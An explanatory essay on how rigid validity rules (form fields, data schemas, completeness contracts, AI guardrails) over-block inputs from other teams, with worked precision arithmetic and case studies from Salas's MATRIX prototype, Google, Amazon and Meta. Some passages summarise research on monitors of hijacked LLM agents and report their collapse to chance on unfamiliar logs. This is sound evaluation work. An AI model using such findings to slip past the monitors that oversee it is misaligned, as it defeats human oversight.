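# Rigid safety rules that fail when the work comes from a different team or tool

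## What a validity rule does and the two ways it can err

A validity rule is a rule, written in advance, that determines whether an input may pass, such as a form, a data record, a benefit claim, a piece of software or a request to an AI model. Organisations rely on these rules because nobody can read everything that arrives and a written rule applies the same way to every case. Some rules are built into software, and others are written in a clerk's manual. Either kind can refuse an input that should have passed, which is a false block, or pass one that should have been refused, which is a missed block. Many false blocks amount to over-blocking, and many missed blocks amount to under-blocking.

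### What a rule is for and what it checks

Suppose a web form has a field for a customer number. The company's numbers have ten digits, so a programmer writes a rule that the field must contain exactly ten characters, each a digit from 0 to 9. The rule is meant to ensure that the company can find the customer's account, but the program checks only the format of the entry.

Usually the check does what it was meant to do. But suppose a customer types 44150 27736, with a space, because the company prints the number that way on its letters. Any clerk could find the account, but the form rejects the number. Another customer swaps two digits and types 4415027763. The form accepts it, even though the number belongs to someone else or to nobody.

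The UK tax authority, HMRC, has a very similar field for its ten-digit taxpayer reference, but its design guidance, *Unique Taxpayer Reference*, is much more permissive. A form should accept ten or thirteen digits, with or without spaces, and with a letter k at the start or end. The program removes the spaces, letters and extra digits before it checks anything. The British government's general guidance on forms, *Help users to Recover from validation errors*, is similar. A form should reject information that cannot be correct (a 13 in the month field), information too ambiguous to use, and blanks where the service needs an answer. It should ignore stray hyphens, brackets and full stops, which people paste in by accident and dictation software inserts.

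The space in a customer number is a convention, meaning a habit of form that could differ without making the work worse. Names, formats, the order of parts and the type of document are often conventions too. The programmer in the example meant to require a usable number but accidentally also required one way of typing it.

Legal philosophers have a more general account of this gap. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, treats a rule as a generalisation that stands in for a background justification. For example, a minimum driving age of sixteen stands in for the aim that only responsible people should drive. In Schauer's terms, the age limit is over-inclusive because it keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road, and under-inclusive because it lets some reckless adults drive. For a rule that refuses things, over-inclusion produces false blocks and under-inclusion produces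 missed blocks.

Schauer also distinguishes rules from rules of thumb. People drop a rule of thumb whenever it conflicts with its purpose. A true rule is "entrenched", meaning it settles the case even when the result conflicts with the rule's own justification. A waiter who sees the guide dog can reconsider, but the web form can only apply the ten-digit pattern, because the programmer didn't include the reason for it.

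### Contracts, schemas and guardrails

Three kinds of validity rule are common in computing. One is the *schema*, a description of the fields, types and allowed values that data must have. JSON Schema is a widely used language for writing schemas (JSON is a text format that programs use to exchange data). *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines a schema as a list of rules that classifies every possible document as valid or invalid. Under the draft, the result may depend only on the schema and the input, so a schema can require ten digits but cannot check whether a customer with that number exists. The draft also treats two strings as equal only if they match character for character, so a number written with a space and the same number written without one are different inputs.

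A *contract* is a machine-checked list of what a piece of work must contain or satisfy before anyone accepts it. The word is also used more broadly in data engineering, where Bitol's *Open Data Contract Standard (ODCS)* (2025) defines a data contract as an agreement between the producer of some data and its consumers, with sections for the schema, data quality, pricing, support and the team responsible. A program can test only some of these. A completeness contract is simpler. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) describes one that lists the classes of source document a case file needs, such as particular kinds of policy. If a listed class is missing, the program blocks the decision and escalates the case. The program can't determine whether the documents that are present cover the case.

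A *guardrail* is a check that can block an AI model's input, output or actions. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* gives an example in which a user asks a company's customer-support assistant to solve 2x + 3 = 11. Before the assistant sees the message, a separate model judges whether it is a request for help with maths homework. If it is, the program stops the request. A model's judgement is looser than a pattern of digits, but the rule was still written before the input arrived, and it can err in the same two ways. For example, it might block a customer who wants help with the arithmetic on an invoice.

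OpenAI contrasts guardrails with human review, in which the system pauses until a person approves or rejects an action. The homework check has no such pause. It is a hard stop, which means the person it blocks cannot override it on the spot. The harm from a false block depends heavily on whether it is a hard stop or a warning the user can click past.

### Counting the two errors

To measure a rule, someone has to judge whether each input was good or bad based on the rule's purpose, without considering whether the rule accepted it. Each input then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it was good or bad and whether the rule accepted or rejected it.

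| | Bad input | Good input |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | *a*: correct block | *b*: false block |
| Passed | *c*: missed block | *d*: correct pass |

Medicine uses the same table for diagnostic tests, with "infected" for bad and "tested positive" for blocked; *Is “no test is better than a bad test”?*, a 2020 paper on mass testing for COVID-19, sets it out in this form. Four ratios follow from it:

- Sensitivity, the share of bad inputs that the rule blocks, is *a* / (*a* + *c*).
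- Specificity, the share of good inputs that the rule lets through, is *d* / (*b* + *d*).
- The false-block rate is *b* / (*b* + *d*), which is one minus specificity.
- Precision, the share of blocks that are correct, is *a* / (*a* + *b*).

Sensitivity alone is a poor measure of a safety rule. In JSON Schema, the schema `false` rejects every document, so as a safety rule it would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. The schema `true` accepts every document and would have the reverse scores. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, propose measuring defences against impersonation on video calls by an "attack prevention rate" and a "benign pass-through rate", which closely resemble sensitivity and specificity. They warn against reporting the prevention rate by itself, because a system could score well by interrupting every call.

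Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can mislead just as badly. If three quarters of the files in a test are bad, a rule that refuses every file is 75% accurate.

### When bad inputs are rare

Sensitivity is the share of bad inputs that the rule refuses, and specificity is the share of good inputs that it accepts. A person who has just been refused wants to know how likely it is that the refusal was right. This probability is called precision, and it depends on the base rate, the share of all arriving inputs that are bad.

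Suppose 1,000 inputs arrive and 10 of them are bad, a base rate of 1%. The rule catches 95% of the bad inputs and wrongly blocks 2% of the good ones. On average, it blocks 9.5 bad inputs and 19.8 of the 990 good ones. Only 9.5 of the 29.3 blocks are correct, so precision is about 32%.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the general formula. With π for the base rate, it is:

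precision = (π × sensitivity) / (π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × false-block rate)

The rows show how much the formula's answer changes when the base rate changes and the rule stays the same.

| Base rate | Bad inputs blocked, per 1,000 arriving | Good inputs blocked, per 1,000 arriving | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| 10% | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 20 | 5% |

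When bad inputs are rare, catching more of them barely improves precision. If the rule in the 1% row caught every bad input, precision would rise from 32% to 34%. Halving the false-block rate to 1% would raise it to 49%. Ho and colleagues give a similar example with a base rate of 0.1%. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of harmless calls through has a precision of 8.3%, and raising the pass-through rate to 99.9% increases precision to 47.4%.

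Real tools have this problem. *HALLMARK* (2026) is a benchmark for AI systems that look for faulty citations in papers. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the checker and 2% of citations faulty, about 24 of every 25 flagged citations would be false alarms. The true base rate is uncertain because published incident counts cover affected papers rather than individual references, but it is probably low. Abbasi and colleagues studied detectors that read the logs of AI agents (systems that use tools such as email and payment services to carry out tasks) and flag sessions that an attacker has hijacked. At a 2% attack rate, one detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. They also audited eleven published evaluations of such detectors. In the test sets that mixed attacked and normal sessions, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples, so precision measured on them is almost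 no guide to precision where attacks are rare.

Low precision can still be acceptable. Ho and colleagues note that more false alarms can be justified when a rule triggers a callback before a large bank transfer than when it blocks routine calls. The arithmetic only gives the number of good inputs wrongly flagged for each bad one caught.

### Faithful enforcement and a correct rule

Salas writes, "Determinism makes a rule reproducible; it does not make the rule valid." A programmer could test the ten-digit field on a million strings and find that it accepted every string of ten digits and refused everything else, but the field would still refuse the customer who typed a space.

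Engineers have had words for this for a long time. In NASA's *Product Validation*, a chapter of the agency's systems engineering handbook, verification proves that "the product was done right" and validation proves that "the right product was done". Verification compares a product with its written requirements. Validation compares it with what its users need, in the place where they will use it and, where possible, with the actual users at the controls. Systems sometimes pass verification and then fail validation. (The vocabulary is a trap here. When programmers "validate" a record against a schema, they are checking the record. The schema itself may never have had any validation in NASA's sense.)

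A tester can check whether a program enforces a rule faithfully by using the text of the rule and some inputs. To check whether the rule is correct, the tester also needs a judgement of each input that does not come from the rule, and the inputs must resemble the ones the program will really receive. An author's own tests are weakest on this last requirement.

An outside input is an input produced by people or tools that had no part in writing or tuning the rule. Suppose the programmer tests the field on 200 numbers copied from the company's database, which stores them without spaces. All 200 pass, so measured specificity is 100%. Now suppose that three in ten customers type the number with a space. Specificity on their inputs is zero. The specificity that the company will see in use is a weighted average, with *q* for the share of good inputs that come from outside:

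overall specificity = (1 − *q*) × specificity on inside inputs + *q* × specificity on outside inputs

When *q* is 0.3, the rule accepts 70% of good inputs, so it wrongly blocks 297 out of 990. The programmer's test had *q* at zero, so the outside term didn't affect the score. Testing 20,000 more numbers from the same database would still have given 100%.

Apart from the base rate problem, a new team or tool can change a rule's sensitivity and specificity, in a direction that cannot be predicted from the old score. Statisticians usually treat these two measures as fixed properties of a test even when precision changes, and *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a 2021 tutorial, recommends doing so for practical purposes. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market*, a 2020 paper on medical devices, states that this assumption requires similar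 settings and study populations, a condition that a new team or tool can break. Ho and colleagues use the term external validity for the question of whether performance under test conditions still holds in use.

The drop can be extreme. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on one collection of agent logs and tested them on another. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen hijacked session above a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. One type of detector reached 0.996 when they trained and tested it within the second collection. When they trained on the first collection and tested on the second, every detector scored between 0.47 and 0.52. A monitor called AlignmentCheck, which uses a language model to check whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user never set, had trained on neither collection but still scored 0.930 on the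 second. However, with an open model and its standard decision rule, it would raise about nine false alerts for each true one at a 2% attack rate.

Eight cases or pairs of cases from data pipelines, public administration and AI systems show what happened when rules were applied to inputs that the rule writers had not produced. The first is Salas's completeness contract.

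## A completeness contract that blocked every complete file from outside

An AI agent can choose the right action for a bad reason. For example, it might approve a supplier because of a draft policy or an expired waiver, and anyone who checks only the outcome will miss the mistake. Salas, a Microsoft employee who did this research independently, built a prototype called MATRIX to catch such mistakes. Its completeness contract wrongly blocked none of Salas's own files, but it blocked every complete file from outside.

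### What MATRIX does

MATRIX is a layer of ordinary software around an AI agent. The agent reads documents and proposes decisions. The software keeps a permanent log of the policies in force, the accepted facts, the tasks and the evidence for each finished task, and it applies fixed rules to all of these. For example, the agent can't close a task without supplying the evidence that the task's definition requires.

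In one test, Microsoft's language model Phi-4 handled the paperwork for a new vendor with evidence missing for one of six obligations. Phi-4 closed the case anyway in all three runs without MATRIX, but when MATRIX was used, the software sent the task back every time.

The completeness contract checks the labels on the documents in a case file and escalates the case if a required class of document is missing. It can also require particular subject areas, tags or numbers of documents. When it blocks a ruling, the program still records what the model proposed. The model never sees the contract and cannot contest or override a block.

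Suppose a contract for approving suppliers requires a purchasing policy, a privacy policy and a delegation of authority, which is a document naming who may sign. A file with no privacy rules should fail. But if another company keeps its purchasing and privacy rules in a single document labeled "supplier standard", its file might fail too, although nothing is missing from it.

### The test on the author's own files

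Experiment 6 used 30 policy documents and 12 scenarios in which policies conflict. Salas also prepared two incomplete cases by removing a class of document that the contract required. Phi-4 worked through each incomplete case three times in each of two layouts, for 12 runs. It never proposed escalating, but the contract forced an escalation in every run.

This is a good argument for having the rule, because a simple check of the labels detected that a required source was missing and the model did not. Phi-4 was also weak on the ordinary policy conflicts, reaching the exact expected ruling in 27 of 60 runs with one layout and 21 of 60 with the other.

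But a program that escalated everything would also have scored 12 out of 12. After seeing this result, Salas added contracts for the 12 standard scenarios, whose files were complete, and ran each scenario five times in each layout. None of these 120 runs ended in a wrongful escalation.

The number 120 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Repeating a run can change what the model writes, but the contract only checks the labels on the documents, so ten runs of one scenario are close to a single observation, and there were 12 distinct contracts. More importantly, the author wrote the contracts for existing files in the author's own format. Salas acknowledges that the perfect scores are partly "by construction" and only rule out a program that escalates everything.

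Other developers use good cases for the same purpose. *WebAgents* (2026), which describes a system for running AI agents under contracts, pairs 716 deliberate violations with 295 harmless runs that follow the same steps, so a program that refuses everything would fail the test. Controls like these are useful, but if the same people write the contract and the controls, both will probably follow the same conventions.

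### Thirty files from outside

In Experiment 7, Salas tested a completeness contract on files from outside its authoring process. AI agents in separate sessions, each with its own role and information, put together 30 synthetic case files, or "packets". Two fresh sessions then acted as expert reviewers and judged whether each packet was complete, and a later session adjudicated. The reviewers and the adjudicator had no access to the contract.

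The contract was frozen for the test. To pass, it had to catch the incomplete packets and let the complete ones through. If it failed, Salas would treat the experiment's later comparisons as diagnostic only.

| | Incomplete packet | Complete packet |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 23 | 7 |
| Passed | 0 | 0 |

Sensitivity was 100% and specificity was 0%. Accuracy was 23 out of 30 (0.767), the same score a program would get by refusing every packet without opening it.

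Precision was also 23 out of 30, the same as the share of incomplete packets in the test. A block therefore gave no information about whether a packet was complete. If the contract behaved this way in an office where one file in twenty is incomplete, staff would have to review every file and find nothing missing in 19 out of 20. Salas did not measure how much human time such reviews would take.

Could the problem be the reviewers' labels? The two reviewers agreed on 26 of the 30 packets. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so Salas also reports Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for it:

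kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement was 0.867. Both reviewers called most packets incomplete, so they would have agreed on about 61% of packets by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.659. A common scale labels 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement, although *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses the scale, describes the scale's categories as arbitrary.

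These figures fit a pattern in which both reviewers called six packets complete, both called 20 incomplete, and they split on four. If the adjudicator left the agreed verdicts alone, six of the seven packets in the final complete count were ones both reviewers had called complete, and only one had been disputed. Disagreement between the reviewers therefore explains very little of the over-blocking.

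### How much seven packets can show

Seven is a small number, so the zero needs a confidence interval. The usual formula for a 95% interval, where *p* is the observed share and *n* is the number of cases, is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* at zero, this gives zero plus or minus zero, which wrongly implies that seven packets are enough to be certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using the formula on small tests of language models. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which the formula relies on.) They simulated many small tests with known true scores. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that still works when the count is zero.

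For zero passes out of *n*, the Wilson interval runs from zero to 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84). With seven packets, the upper end is 35%. The exact interval, which is more cautious, puts it at 41%. A contract that passed 41% of complete packets would have a 2.5% chance of blocking seven in a row. So the data are compatible with a contract that passes about a third of complete packets from this source, but not with one that passes most of them.

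For the author's own files, the same formula puts the false-block rate below about 3% if all 120 runs are treated as independent. Counting only the 12 distinct contracts raises that upper limit to 24%, which still leaves specificity at 76% or more. The gap between the two experiments is too large for small samples to explain. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Salas does not print the contracts and it is unclear how closely the one in Experiment 7 resembled the earlier 12.

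The interval for the seven packets also assumes that they are independent, which is doubtful because they came from one curation process. If that process always gave some document a label that the contract didn't recognise, a single mismatch could explain all seven blocks. Packets from another team might do better, so the interval applies only to packets made in this way, not to outside files in general.

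Another reason for caution is that the reviewers were AI sessions, and two such sessions can share a blind spot. A human specialist might find gaps in some of the seven packets they called complete. But the contract blocked all 30 packets, so changing the labels cannot raise its specificity above zero. It would not have over-blocked only if all seven were incomplete.

The separation between the sessions was also weak. They shared a file system, and Salas describes the arrangement as procedural, without a security boundary. But a session that had read the contract would probably have produced packets more likely to pass, which would have made the contract look better than it was.

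The most serious limitation is that everything was synthetic and came from one researcher's project. The experiment can show that a contract with a perfect record on its author's files may fail completely elsewhere, but not how often this happens with real case files in organisations. The result is more credible because Salas had no obvious reason to want it. Salas reports the failure in the abstract and makes no claims from the comparisons that depended on the contract.

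### The attempted repair

Salas then tried a repair called semantic normalisation. Normalising data means converting different forms of the same thing into one form before checking it, as HMRC's form does when it removes the spaces from a taxpayer reference. Semantic normalisation does this for meaning. In the invented example, the "supplier standard" could count as a privacy policy because it contains the privacy rules.

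The repaired check was run on an expanded set of 40 packets, 20 that the reviewers considered complete and 20 they considered incomplete. It blocked all 20 incomplete packets but passed only 3 of the 20 complete ones, a specificity of 15%. The Wilson interval for 3 out of 20 is about 5% to 36%, which overlaps almost entirely with the interval for the original contract, so it isn't clear that the repair helped.

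Accuracy is misleading here too. It fell from 0.767 to 0.575, even though the repaired check let some complete packets through and the original had let through none. Half of the new set was complete, so over-blocking lowered accuracy more. A program that refused everything would have scored 0.5 on that set.

Salas calls this a "burned-corpus" diagnostic, not a new transfer test, because the larger set was put together after the original 30 packets had been exposed. Developers who have seen the packets and verdicts can fit a repair to those examples, deliberately or not, and a good score might not carry over to new ones. Such exposure usually inflates a score, which makes 15% even more discouraging. Salas calls for a fresh test on packets withheld from developers whenever a contract changes after they have seen the labels.

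The follow-up papers don't settle the matter. *Change-Provenant Supervision* (Salas, 2026) tests a different check, which looks for damage in the records behind a trained AI model. The check accepted all six harmless variations, such as reordered records or the same JSON data written in an equivalent way, and refused all 16 damaged packages. Deliberately varying the conventions is a sensible way to look for false blocks, but the same research programme built the test, so it covers only variations that its researchers thought of. *Governance Records as Supervision* (Salas, 2026) uses a planning task and a checker that other people wrote, but still names independently authored institutional work as the largest gap in the evidence.

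### What caused the blocks

The contract may well have checked for its author's filing habits rather than for completeness. The published results don't establish this, because Salas does not list the contract's requirements, show a packet that it blocked or count the blocks by requirement.

The supplier example can illustrate at least three possible explanations. The outside file may contain the privacy rules under an unfamiliar label, in which case the contract is enforcing a naming convention. The contract may instead require a delegation of authority for a purchase too small to need one, which would be a mistake about the substance of the work that relabelling could not fix. Or the file may need the delegation, and the reviewers didn't notice it was missing.

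The failed repair is weak evidence that labels were not the only problem. If they had been, a good normaliser should have let most of the complete packets through, but this one may have been poor.

The number of requirements also matters, because a file has to meet every one. Suppose a contract has 20 requirements and each is met by nine out of ten good outside files, independently of the others. Only about 12% of good files would meet all 20 (0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times), and the contract would block seven good files in a row about 40% of the time. A contract with 19 perfect requirements and one that no outside file could meet would block all seven every time. Seven blocks in a row could therefore come from either contract, but the repairs would differ. The second contract would need one requirement replaced, while the first would need small corrections throughout.

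To tell these explanations apart, someone has to open the blocked files and find the requirement each one failed. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach with 30 engineering tasks. When the system's result differs from the expected one, the researchers examine the files to see whether the system broke an engineering requirement, or whether the expected answer is wrong or uses a different interface convention. They don't call their test independent, because they have no documentation that the people who built the system stayed out of writing the tasks.

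Readers should be able to inspect the 30 packets in the same way. Salas describes an accompanying archive with the contracts, inputs and reports of each run, but the manuscript gives no permanent link to it.

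## Data checks in machine-learning pipelines at Google and Meta

Salas's files were synthetic, but large technology companies apply similar rules to real data every day. They retrain many of their machine-learning models, such as the ones that rank posts in a news feed, every few hours or days on the newest data. Engineers call the columns of this data features, and the code that produces a feature often belongs to a different team from the model. If that code breaks, the model learns from damaged data, so engineers put automatic checks between the code and the model.

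### Writing a schema and amending it

Two of the best-known tools for these checks are Google's TensorFlow Data Validation (TFDV) and Amazon's Deequ. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) explains that Google runs such checks because errors in the input data can cancel out any gain from better training methods. With either tool, an engineer can write constraints by hand or have the tool scan existing data and suggest some. The tool then checks each new batch against them.

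*Auto-Validate* (Song and He, 2021) reproduces Amazon's sample Deequ code, which checks a table of reviews. One constraint allows only US, UK, DE, JP or FR in the `marketplace` column. The table below adds three invented constraints for the same data.

| Kind of constraint | Example | A batch that would trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Type | `year` is an integer | `year` arrives as text |
| Allowed values | `marketplace` is US, UK, DE, JP or FR | Some rows contain ES |
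| Share of non-null values | At least 95% of rows have a `year` | 8% of rows have no `year` |
| Drift | No marketplace's share of rows changes by more than 5 percentage points between batches | The US share falls from 50% to 42% |

TFDV computes statistics for the whole batch and compares them with the schema. The reference page that TensorFlow publishes gives the exact condition for each alarm. For drift in a text column, one measure is the largest change in any single value's share:

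drift = maximum over all values *v* of | share of *v* in the new batch − share of *v* in the previous batch |

When a check fires, someone has to decide whether the data or the schema is wrong. Suppose the company opens a Spanish marketplace and ES appears in the data. The data is correct, so the engineer adds ES to the schema's list of allowed values. Alternatively, the engineer can lower `min_domain_mass` from 1 to 0.99, which lets up to 1% of values fall outside the list. This would also let through misspelled marketplaces, within the same 1% limit.

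Sometimes a check flags a difference that looks like a mere convention but affects the model. One Google team found that a text feature was in camel case (like `NewYork`) in the training data but in lower case when the model was in use. A person would read both spellings the same way, but a model can treat them as unrelated values. The team added a step that converts the training data to lower case, and the model improved.

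Suggested constraints save work but can be far too narrow. When Song and He gave TFDV a column of dates from March 2019, it suggested a rule that allowed only the dates already in the column, which would have rejected 1 April. TFDV's documentation strongly advises developers to review what the tool infers. Song and He found that without such review, TFDV raised false alarms on over 90% of text columns in Microsoft's production data, and Deequ on over 20%.

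These figures count columns with at least one false alarm, so they don't mean that TFDV rejected 90% of values. The benchmark also put methods that memorise a list at a disadvantage, because each tool learned from only the first tenth of a column, at most 100 values in the Microsoft set, and then had to accept the rest. An engineer with a year of data would get a better list, but it still wouldn't include future dates.

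### The alert that Meta's engineers silenced

*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes what Meta tried after its engineers found that its schema checks missed many important failures. The company's pipelines could have tens of thousands of features, and the engineers responsible for a model often hadn't created its features and knew little about them. Some features were almost always broken because of bugs outside those engineers' control.

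The company encouraged engineers to set alerts on completeness, the share of rows in which a feature has a value. An alert notified the on-call engineer if a feature's completeness dropped by more than 30%. The alerts produced too many false alarms, and engineers silenced them. Some got better results by tuning the threshold by hand, but this took a lot of effort, and the best threshold varied widely between datasets. Eventually they abandoned the method.

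Suppose a pipeline has 20,000 features and each has a one in 10,000 chance of a large but harmless drop on a given day. The engineer would get an average of two false alarms a day, but they would probably come in bursts because many features are closely related. For example, a pipeline might record separately whether someone watched a video for one, two and five seconds, and one bug could break all three features.

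Many of the alarms may also have correctly reported missing data. Shankar and colleagues count an alarm as false if the model's performance doesn't suffer, but a model can often lose an unimportant feature with no visible effect. The engineers cared about the model's performance, and completeness was only a proxy for it, much as age is only a proxy in Schauer's driving example.

Unlike Salas's contract, the Meta alert was not a hard stop. Engineers could turn it off when it fired too often, and then it caught nothing. The conference version of the study, *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2023), explains that engineers explicitly ask for a minimum recall (sensitivity) but also implicitly need a minimum precision to keep paying attention. Shankar and colleagues also cite an earlier industrial case study, by Lwakatare and colleagues, in which most engineering teams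 ignored data-validation alerts, partly because the alerts didn't show which rows or columns were broken.

Shankar and colleagues don't say how many alerts the old system sent or what share were false. Their story is good evidence that engineers will silence a noisy check, but it doesn't include a false-block rate or compare other teams' features with those the model's own team built.

### What each error costs

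Meta needed a check that could stop a newly trained model from replacing the old one. The check had to keep broken models from going live without blocking so many updates that the old model became stale.

A bug can keep harming a model's predictions after engineers fix it. For example, if a new release of an app has no sound, the current model's audio features will be wrong and its predictions will get worse. A new model then trains on the bad data. The usual test before release may not catch the problem, because the test data comes from the same batch and has the same fault. When engineers fix the sound, the features return to normal, but the new model has learned from abnormal ones, so its predictions go wrong again.

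Whether a false alarm or a missed failure is worse depends on the case. A model might be nearly as good as a fresh one when it is a day old, but not after it has missed a month of changes in users' behaviour. A company could estimate the cost of each error and set the threshold accordingly, but Shankar and colleagues required the check to catch 90% of failures and then tried to reduce the false alarms.

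### Partition summaries and GATE

The approach starts with partition summaries. A partition is one day of data, which can take up several petabytes. For each feature, a program stores a few statistics for the day, such as the mean and the completeness. It can then compare a new day with each of many earlier days without rereading the raw data. Comparing with many days matters because people behave differently at weekends, and a check that compares Saturday only with Friday will often raise a false alarm.

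Shankar and colleagues first used these summaries to improve existing checks, including the one for drops in completeness, but there were still too many false alarms. They then built a new method called GATE, which works as follows:

1. It groups features that tend to move together, using about a month of past summaries. Each feature belongs to one group.
2. For each feature, it calculates six statistics: completeness, mean, standard deviation, number of distinct values, share of the most common value, and how far the whole distribution has moved since the previous day.
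3. It converts each statistic into a z-score, which measures how unusual today's value is compared with the past week: *z* = (today's value − seven-day average) / seven-day standard deviation.
4. It ignores the sign of the z-scores and averages them within each group. The day is now a list of numbers, six for each group.
5. It measures the distance between today's list and the most similar earlier days on which nothing failed. If the average distance is too large, it raises an alert.

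An engineer can then look up the most abnormal groups of features and the most abnormal features within them. In one case, a model had performed badly for several days and nobody had found the cause. Most of its more than 10,000 features had at least one abnormal statistic, but the most abnormal group in GATE's results contained many audio features, which suggested a bug in the audio.

GATE prevents most of the false alarms by averaging z-scores across groups of features. If one feature in a group of ten has a z-score of 8 for completeness and the other nine are at 0.5, the group's average is only 1.25. If all ten are at 8, the average is 8. However, one important feature could break without changing its group's average much, so GATE might miss it.

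### How much GATE improved precision

The test used two datasets from Instagram, each with at least 20,000 features and about a month of data from the summer of 2022. A day counted as a failure if the model's error rose too far, its predicted probabilities were too far off or clicks fell too much. Shankar and colleagues defined three levels of severity, and an engineer confirmed that the failures were real problems.

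The evaluation compared methods by their precision at the threshold that caught 90% of failures. GATE's precision was on average 2.9 times the baseline's on the first dataset and 1.3 times on the second, or 2.1 times overall. The baseline was a nearest-neighbour method from earlier research, so the 2.1-fold gain doesn't show how much better GATE was than the alert that engineers had abandoned.

The method judges whole days, so the evidence is also thinner than it looks from the number of features. At the strictest level, 17% of days in the first dataset were failures, which is about five days. In the second dataset, 44% to 59% of days were failures, depending on the level. An alarm that went off every day would therefore have had a precision of 44% to 59%, which left much less room for improvement. The 90% threshold was also chosen from the same days on which the method was scored. A team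 using GATE would have to set its threshold in advance and would probably do somewhat worse.

Shankar and colleagues say that GATE reduced alert fatigue among on-call engineers, but they don't give a count. I expect the reduction is real, since the grouping removes an obvious source of repeated alarms.

This test concerns change over time. The features came from many teams, but those teams stayed the same, and nobody measured what happened when a new team's data arrived. In the first week of use, GATE's alerts seemed almost random because it had too few earlier days for comparison. This suggests that it would also have difficulty with a new team's features, which would have no history.

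### Patterns learned from millions of columns

Song and He's own method, Auto-Validate, uses other tables to make up for having little past data. It learns patterns for machine-generated text, such as timestamps and ID codes, from about 7 million columns in a Microsoft data lake (a large shared store of files).

Suppose a new column contains times such as `9/12/2019 9:07:45 AM`. Many patterns fit. A narrow one requires the letters AM, and a broader one allows any two letters. To choose between them, Auto-Validate looks at every stored column in which at least one value fits the pattern, and calculates the share of values that don't fit:

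estimated false-alarm rate of a pattern = average, over those columns, of (values that don't fit / all values)

In Song and He's example, one stored column has 12 times, two in the afternoon. The AM pattern fails on those two, so its failure rate for that column is 2/12. A pattern that allows only one digit for the hour fails on eight, and the broader pattern fits all 12. Auto-Validate picks the pattern with the lowest estimated failure rate, provided the rate is below a set limit and enough columns contain a match. The full version also splits long strings into parts and tolerates a few odd values, such as markers for missing data, unless their share rises significantly.

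On Microsoft data, the full version had a reported precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.88. Precision here means the share of columns in which the rule wrongly flagged none of the later values, so about 4% of columns had a false alarm. This measure is closer to specificity than to the share of alarms that are correct. Recall is the share of other columns that the rule rejected, which tests whether it would detect a swap between two columns. Rules that raised a false alarm scored zero.

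Both figures cover only 571 of the 1,000 columns in the sample. The other 429 had no useful pattern, often because they contained ordinary language. If those columns went unchecked, recall over the whole sample would be about 50%. Scores were also lower on a second set of columns from British government health files, many of which people had edited by hand.

### Whose habits does an inferred rule follow?

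Inferring rules does seem to reduce the influence of a single author. Song and He asked five programmers, each with at least five years' experience, to write patterns for 20 columns. Two failed to produce working patterns. The other three programmers' patterns had an average precision of 0.47, compared with 1.0 for Auto-Validate on the same columns. Three people is a tiny sample, but their patterns failed in the same way as TFDV's rules, by fitting the values already seen and rejecting valid values that came later.

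But Auto-Validate replaces the rule writer's habits with the conventions in past data. If nearly every program at a company writes dates as 9/12/2019, the learned pattern will reject 2019-09-12 from a new team. Song and He's test can't count this as a false block, because it treats columns with a different pattern as errors to catch. Their precision figure therefore covers later values from the same column, not another team's version of the same information.

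*Auto-Test* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing other people's data. Each rule first checks what kind of column it is, for example whether at least 85% of the values look like countries, and then flags only values that look very unlike a country. The method learns both thresholds from a large collection of tables and then applies the rules to tables it has not seen. Chen and colleagues labelled 2,400 real columns for their benchmark and report higher accuracy than the alternatives, including the 2023 language model GPT-4.

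They also show how past data can cause false alarms. Earlier methods flagged "omayra", a valid but uncommon first name, as an error because it was missing from a language tool's vocabulary. A stricter threshold for flagging helps, but people with rare names are still the most likely to have their records refused.

### Rules written by language models

Newer systems use a language model to write the rules. In *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs*, Glock, Wöß and colleagues (2026) give a model a faulty record that existing checks missed and ask it for rules that would catch the error. Their program, LeDQER, discards rules that don't run or don't catch the original error. It then selects a small set of the remaining rules that together catch as many errors as possible.

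When no false alarms were allowed, the selected rules caught at least half of the faulty records in four of the five datasets. In the fifth, a set of tax records, allowing up to six false alarms raised the share caught by about 70 percentage points, to 99.6%. Allowing more false alarms was a much worse trade for flight records, where the share caught rose by only 9% and false alarms rose by 6.7%.

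LeDQER's reported false-alarm count is zero because it selects rules that raise no false alarms on the test data, and Glock and colleagues report results on that same data. A new dataset could produce some false alarms, especially if it came from another organisation.

An example from Glock and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate an error from a convention. Austrian Post, which worked on the study, requires postcodes in the form 1220, although Austrians often write A-1220. A rule that flags the A correctly enforces the company's requirement, but a program could also remove the A, as HMRC's form removes spaces, and the address would be just as good. The model can't infer the company's preference from the record alone. When the researchers specified the wrong column and the type of error, the model's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 0.33.

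*Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) describes a method that first identifies statistically typical data and then has a model write rules. Such a method can favor the majority's practices, because a small team's records may not look typical if they use a valid but unusual format.

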